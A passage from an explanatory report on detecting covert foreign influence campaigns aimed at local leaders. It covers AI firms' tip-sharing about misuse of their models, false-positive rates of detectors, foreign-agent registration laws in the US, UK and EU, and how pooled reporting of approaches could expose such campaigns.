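Many of these investigations began with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to the operator at Radio Lengo Songo. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its own platform, which led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation that produced posts in batches of exactly 50. OpenAI began investigating the "Manuel Godsin" articles after a lead from Meta. Anthropic also shares technical details with other companies, such as the hosting identifier common to LKM's sites, so they can find parts of a network that Anthropic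 cannot see.

Each company, however, loses sight of a campaign once it goes live and may see only part of the planning. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages. For example, the user behind the Godsin articles asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini.

The largest gap in AI companies' logs is the use of models that anyone can download, which leaves no record with the companies. OpenAI reports that China's "cyber special operations", as one user called them, favour Chinese models of this kind. The logs also miss work that people do without AI, such as the recruitment of the Moldovan priests.

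### What a positive result means

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose a region has 10,000 local leaders and a sponsor has recruited 50 of them. A test that catches 90% of the recruits and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag 45 recruits and 199 other leaders. Only about 18% of the 244 people flagged would be recruits.

The table compares this example with the error rates Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured for the detector that looks for similar meaning. They measured those rates on Telegram news channels, so the rates are only a rough guide to how the detector would perform with clergy or doctors.

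| Test | Recruits flagged, out of 50 | Others flagged, out of 9,950 | Share of those flagged who are recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example (catches 90%, wrongly flags 2%) | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Campaign with four posts a day (80%, 0.3%) | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Hardest quiet campaign (80%, 16.6%) | 40 | 1,652 | 2% |

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Applying another test with the same 90% and 2% rates to the 244 people would flag about 40 recruits and four others, so about 91% of those flagged twice would be recruits. But two tests based on public posts are likely to make the same mistakes. A priest who reposts everything his diocese publishes will match other priests in both wording and timing, so both tests will wrongly flag him.

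A flag alone therefore doesn't justify accusing anyone. Publishing the 244 names would smear 199 innocent people, some of whom could lose a parish or a medical practice. It could also help a sponsor who wants people to stop trusting their clergy and doctors. A flag is a reason for a person to look further, first for an ordinary explanation and then for evidence of a different kind, such as a payment or a report from someone the sponsor approached.

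Evidence about a group can be much stronger than evidence about any of its members. If a test normally flags 2% of priests and suddenly flags 20 of the 100 in one diocese, a common source has probably given them the same message, but nobody can yet say which of them knew about it. Some may not even have written the posts on their own channels. The team at the Church of St Panteleimon in Bălți, for example, said it had not written the political posts on the church's channel.

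## Finding a campaign through money trails and the people approached

The public learned about the payments in the Moldovan church campaign mainly because priests talked to reporters. Several governments try to record such payments in advance by requiring the people involved to declare them.

### The US Foreign Agents Registration Act

Suppose Father Bicu had served a parish in Ohio, and organisers in Moscow had offered him $1,200 to preach against an American treaty. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 to combat foreign propaganda, would have required him to register with the Justice Department. The law covers anyone in the United States who does political, publicity, fundraising or lobbying work at the request or under the direction of a "foreign principal", which can be a government, a party, a company, a charity or almost any person abroad. The duty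 to register still applies when the work is done through a front that the foreign principal mostly finances.

He would have had to register within ten days of agreeing and before starting work, disclose the agreement and the money, and file updates every six months. Any material he distributed for the sponsor would have needed a label saying so. The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists exemptions for diplomats, lawyers in court, ordinary commerce, and religious or academic work, among others. The religious exemption does not apply to anyone who engages in political activities for a foreign principal, so it would not have protected a priest paid to preach against a treaty.

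A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors have sometimes struggled to prove wilfulness, according to ICNL (2026), which advises non-profits on the law. The department can also send a letter of inquiry or ask a court to order someone to register. However, a federal appeals court has held that the department cannot compel registration once the work has stopped, and a short campaign, such as a priest preaching for three weeks before a vote, would probably end before the letter arrived.

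In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage and told the Justice Department to focus on civil enforcement. In September 2026 the department reminded the public of the law and asked people to report unregistered agents. It is also considering rules that would widen exemptions for companies and law firms and clarify how to label digital material, but Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) notes that the department has given no publication date.

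Prosecutors can also use Section 951, a law against acting for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. They used it against Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, who pleaded guilty in May 2026. Yaoning Sun had worked on her election campaign. According to her plea agreement, as reported by Newsday (2026), she and Sun, then her fiancé, promoted Chinese government propaganda on a website called U.S. News Center. *Former CA Mayor Pleads Guilty to Acting as a Chinese Agent* dates this conduct to 2020–2022, before she joined the city council, so her plea does not show that she acted for Beijing in office. The case became public more than three years after voters elected her.

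### Britain's registration scheme

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme took effect in July 2025. Anyone a foreign state instructs to carry out political influence activities in the UK, or to arrange for others to do so, must register. A stricter "enhanced" tier covers a much wider range of work for states that ministers name, currently including Russia and Iran. According to DLA Piper (2026), the deadline to register is 28 days under the political tier and ten days under the enhanced tier, which also requires registration before work starts. Failing to register can bring up to two years in prison, or five under the enhanced tier. Diplomats, lawyers doing legal work and recognised news publishers have exemptions.

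The scheme is narrower than FARA because its political tier does not cover work for a private foreign sponsor. It would cover a priest in Birmingham whom the Russian government told to preach, but it might not cover one who took money from an oligarch acting on his own.

The public register held 11 entries on 5 March 2026, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026). This figure is a poor measure of compliance, because most enhanced-tier entries are not published and nobody knows how many people should have registered. The government promised an annual report with fuller figures after June 2026. The Independent's *Scheme to register foreign agents comes into force* reported that China was not in the enhanced tier when the scheme began, and in May 2026 a member of the House of Lords was still asking whether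 ministers would add it.

Australia has had a similar scheme for longer, but the Australian Parliament's *Committee comment* found very few registrations and minimal enforcement over six years. It added that enforcement had focused almost exclusively on China "with little success". Canada still had no working registry in June 2026, according to Foster Moore's *Registry News* (2026).

### The EU's rules on political advertising

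The European Union's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, covers paid messages rather than foreign agents and has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label naming the sponsor and a notice with details such as the amount paid. Firms that sell advertising services must keep records for seven years, and they may not serve most sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election or referendum. National regulators can fine companies that break the rules up to 6% of their annual turnover.

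The definition covers messages spread "by any means" to influence a vote or legislation, so a paid sermon arguably counts. Opinions expressed in a personal capacity do not count, nor does editorial content unless a third party paid for it. The rules therefore depend on the payment, which a covert sponsor hides. They also did not apply in Moldova, which is outside the EU.

Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in 2025, saying the rules were unworkable. Sponsors who can't buy ads there may have more reason to look for people to carry their message.

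### Open Payments

Open Payments is the American database of what drug and medical device makers give doctors. The companies file the reports, and the government has published them on a searchable website since 2014. Very small gifts are exempt unless they add up over the year. The law sets a fine for each unreported payment, and a much larger one if the company knowingly hid it. Doctors can check and dispute the entries before publication.

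The system works better than a register of agents partly because the companies are known, keep accounts and sell lawful products. A foreign intelligence service or a front organisation would not file, so the database would miss a doctor paid by a hidden political sponsor to criticise a vaccine.

Disclosure seems to have changed companies' behaviour only slightly. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (2021), by Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda, compared states new to disclosure with states that already required it, and estimated that payments fell by 2% on average. The fall was smaller for heavily marketed drugs and for the doctors who prescribed most. *Let the Sun Shine In* (2020), by the same researchers, found a larger effect on prescribing after a 2009 Massachusetts law. Prescriptions for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics fell among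 Massachusetts doctors near the state border, compared with doctors just across it. However, the law also restricted gifts, so disclosure may not explain the whole fall.

Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found in *Effect of the Public Disclosure of Industry Payments Information on Patients* (2019) that publishing industry payments to doctors did not increase the share of people who knew whether their own doctor had taken any. A companion study found that trust in doctors fell whether or not patients knew of any payments to their own doctor. A register of paid clergy could likewise make parishioners suspicious of priests who had never taken money.

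### Which recruits the rules would cover

The table applies each system to three hypothetical recruits, all of whom a sponsor abroad pays in secret.

| System | Priest paid to preach against a treaty | Doctor paid to criticise a vaccine | Councillor paid to back an investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARA | Must register | Must register if the aim is to influence policy or public opinion on it | Must register if working at the sponsor's request |
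| UK scheme | Must register if a foreign state gave the instruction | Must register if the instruction came from Russia or Iran, or if it came from another state and the aim is political | Must register if the instruction came from Russia or Iran; a purely local decision may otherwise fall outside |
| EU advertising rules | The payment arguably requires disclosure | Covered only if the message concerns a vote or legislation | Cover paid messages, but not the councillor's own vote |
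| Open Payments | Not covered | Covered only if a drug or device maker pays | Not covered |

A sponsor hiding behind an invented company will not declare itself, and unwitting recruits can't do so on its behalf because they don't know it exists. FARA and the British scheme also don't cover domestic sponsors, such as a local company that secretly pays a mayor. These laws are most useful against recruits who know about the sponsor. They give a nervous priest, for example, a good reason to refuse, and they let prosecutors bring a charge without proving that the message was false or that anybody believed it.

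### What the people approached could report

A campaign that recruits 10% of the leaders it approaches fails to recruit nine for every one it wins over, and some of those nine will have noticed something odd. In 2020 a Chinese consulate twice asked Roger Roth, a Wisconsin state senator, to introduce a resolution praising China's response to COVID-19. Chinese officials had already drafted the resolution. Roth said he first thought the email was a hoax. He made the request public, and other legislators could then recognise a similar one.

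If each of n people independently reports an approach with probability r, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. A single report of a strange email may achieve little, because the official who reads it will probably just file it. Suppose an office investigates only after three people describe the same sender or request. With 300 people approached and a 1% reporting rate, the chances of zero, one and two reports are about 5%, 15% and 22%, which leaves about a 58% chance of three or more.

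The last column below divides the 300 people equally among 20 offices that never share information, such as separate dioceses, medical boards and police forces.

| Share of people who report | At least one report anywhere | At least three reports at a single shared office | At least three reports at any one of 20 separate offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 19% | 0.1% |
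| 1% | 95% | 58% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 99.8% | 94% | 6% |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 52% |

At a reporting rate of 2%, at least one person would almost certainly report the campaign. An office that received all the reports would probably notice the pattern, but twenty separate offices would almost certainly miss it. Pooling reports can therefore do more to expose a campaign than persuading twice as many people to report.

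People are less likely to report an approach that looks harmless. If 5% of people find an approach suspicious and a fifth of those report it, the reporting rate is 1%. A polite invitation from a plausible research centre might make only 0.5% suspicious, which lowers the rate to 0.1%. Even a shared office would then almost certainly not receive three reports. The researchers who worked for "Mia Clark" didn't know of anything to report.

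The calculation also assumes that people decide independently. In Moldova, deschide.md alleged that senior clergy were recruiting the travellers, so a worried priest might have had to complain to the people who had invited him. Whole dioceses could stay silent for the same reason. A reporting channel outside the hierarchy would help, such as one run by an association of several churches.

Any such office would also receive many reports of harmless messages. If 10,000 local leaders each got one odd but honest message a year and 1% reported it, that would be about 100 reports a year. Some people might also use reports to denounce a rival. Staff should therefore ask for the message itself and record the sender, the claimed organisation, the phone number and what the sender wanted. They should not compare only the wording, because a language model can write a different letter to every leader.

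### Advice for local leaders

The most detailed official advice for American local leaders is the July 2022 notice from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. NCSC (2022) tells them to find out who a foreign partner is, where its money comes from and which government body has authority over it. It also recommends making agreements public, refusing terms that restrict dealings with other countries, and comparing experiences with other cities. One American city's agreement with a Chinese city barred its officials from sending delegations to Taiwan, and its Taiwanese residents objected strongly when they found out.

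There seems to be no widely used equivalent for clergy or doctors. The closest guidance deals with money in general. The Charity Commission for England and Wales tells trustees, including those of religious charities, to know their donors, and medical bodies warn doctors about gifts that could affect their treatment of patients. Neither covers a friendly stranger who offers a priest a free trip and suggests a topic for a sermon. A diocese could quickly adapt the 2022 notice to do so.

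Impersonation is easier to guard against. Someone who receives an unexpected instruction can call the supposed sender on a number from an official directory or an earlier letter, rather than one given in the message. Such a call would have exposed the forged instructions to schools in Peru and Ecuador. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, helped run an exercise that taught Arizona election officials similar habits, including regular impersonation checks, secure communication channels and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

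Calling back confirms who sent a message but not who is paying them, because a front organisation has a real telephone and staff who will answer it. A better check for a suspected front is to ask someone it claims to work with, such as one of the experts listed on the International Burke Institute's website.

### What has happened to the US offices

The 2022 notice told local leaders to bring their doubts to the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security or a regional fusion centre, where agencies share intelligence. They can still do so, but the federal government has since cut many of the staff who could compare such reports across the country. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) describes the changes:

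- The FBI closed its task force on foreign influence, which had shared information with state and local officials and social media companies.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence scaled back its Foreign Malign Influence Center and moved many of its duties to other offices.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost about a third of its workforce, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation about elections.
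- The State Department closed the Global Engagement Center, which coordinated responses to foreign propaganda.

CISA restored some support before the November 2026 midterm elections, but some officials said it came too late (DiMolfetta, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*, 2026). Earlier cuts had weakened relationships and left fewer resources for smaller jurisdictions, where a campaign aimed at local leaders would operate. Days before the vote, CNN reported that federal channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026).

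These offices dealt mainly with elections, and a village priest would probably never have called them. Their loss matters more for the next step, which is noticing that a priest in Ohio, a doctor in Iowa and a mayor in Utah all heard from the same invented foundation. The country has moved some way from the table's third column towards its fourth.

### Objections to registers and reporting

Critics of registration laws argue that governments use them against people they dislike. The United States prosecuted the civil rights activist W. E. B. Du Bois under FARA in 1951, and a judge acquitted him. Russia has used its "foreign agent" law to cripple independent groups, and Georgia's government presented a 2025 law as a copy of the American one. In September 2025 President Trump told terrorism task forces to investigate non-governmental organisations with close foreign ties for possible FARA violations.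 *Congressional Spotlight on FARA* (2026) describes a bill that would make certain tax-exempt groups register if they take money from a "foreign country of concern".

Supporters reply that registration bans nothing and only lets the public judge a message knowing its source. That is true on paper, but registering costs money, can make a church or charity look like a foreign puppet, and may require it to reveal details that endanger a dissident abroad. ICNL proposes defining an agent more clearly and limiting foreign principals to governments and political parties. This would protect many honest groups that take foreign grants, but it would also miss some sponsors who work through private foundations, unless prosecutors could prove that a government was behind them. The narrower version still seems better, since the broad one has caught few covert campaigns and gives officials wide discretion.

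Monitoring religious bodies is harder to defend. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, New York police spent years mapping Muslim neighbourhoods and sending informants into mosques. A senior officer testified in 2012 that the mapping unit's work had not led to a single terrorism investigation in about six years. Recording and analysing every sermon in a region would be just as intrusive, and AI would make it cheap. A reporting office can avoid this by keeping records of approaches, not sermons. It could also let churches and professional bodies hold the reports, delete old ones, and require a court order before police see a named person's file.

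Leaders of immigrant communities have particular reason to worry about being suspected. After Wang's case became public, Ted Tseng, who had moved to Arcadia from Taiwan nearly 40 years earlier, told the Associated Press he feared "our image has been damaged" (*In a California Chinese enclave, a mayor's guilty plea stokes fears*, ABC News, 2026). The 2022 notice warned against "blanket suspicion" and noted that Chinese Americans are often themselves victims of the Chinese government. Suspicion also makes campaigns harder to detect, because these leaders are often the first people a foreign sponsor approaches. If fear of becoming a suspect halved their reporting rate from 1% to 0.5%, a shared office's chance of receiving three reports would fall from 58% to 19%.
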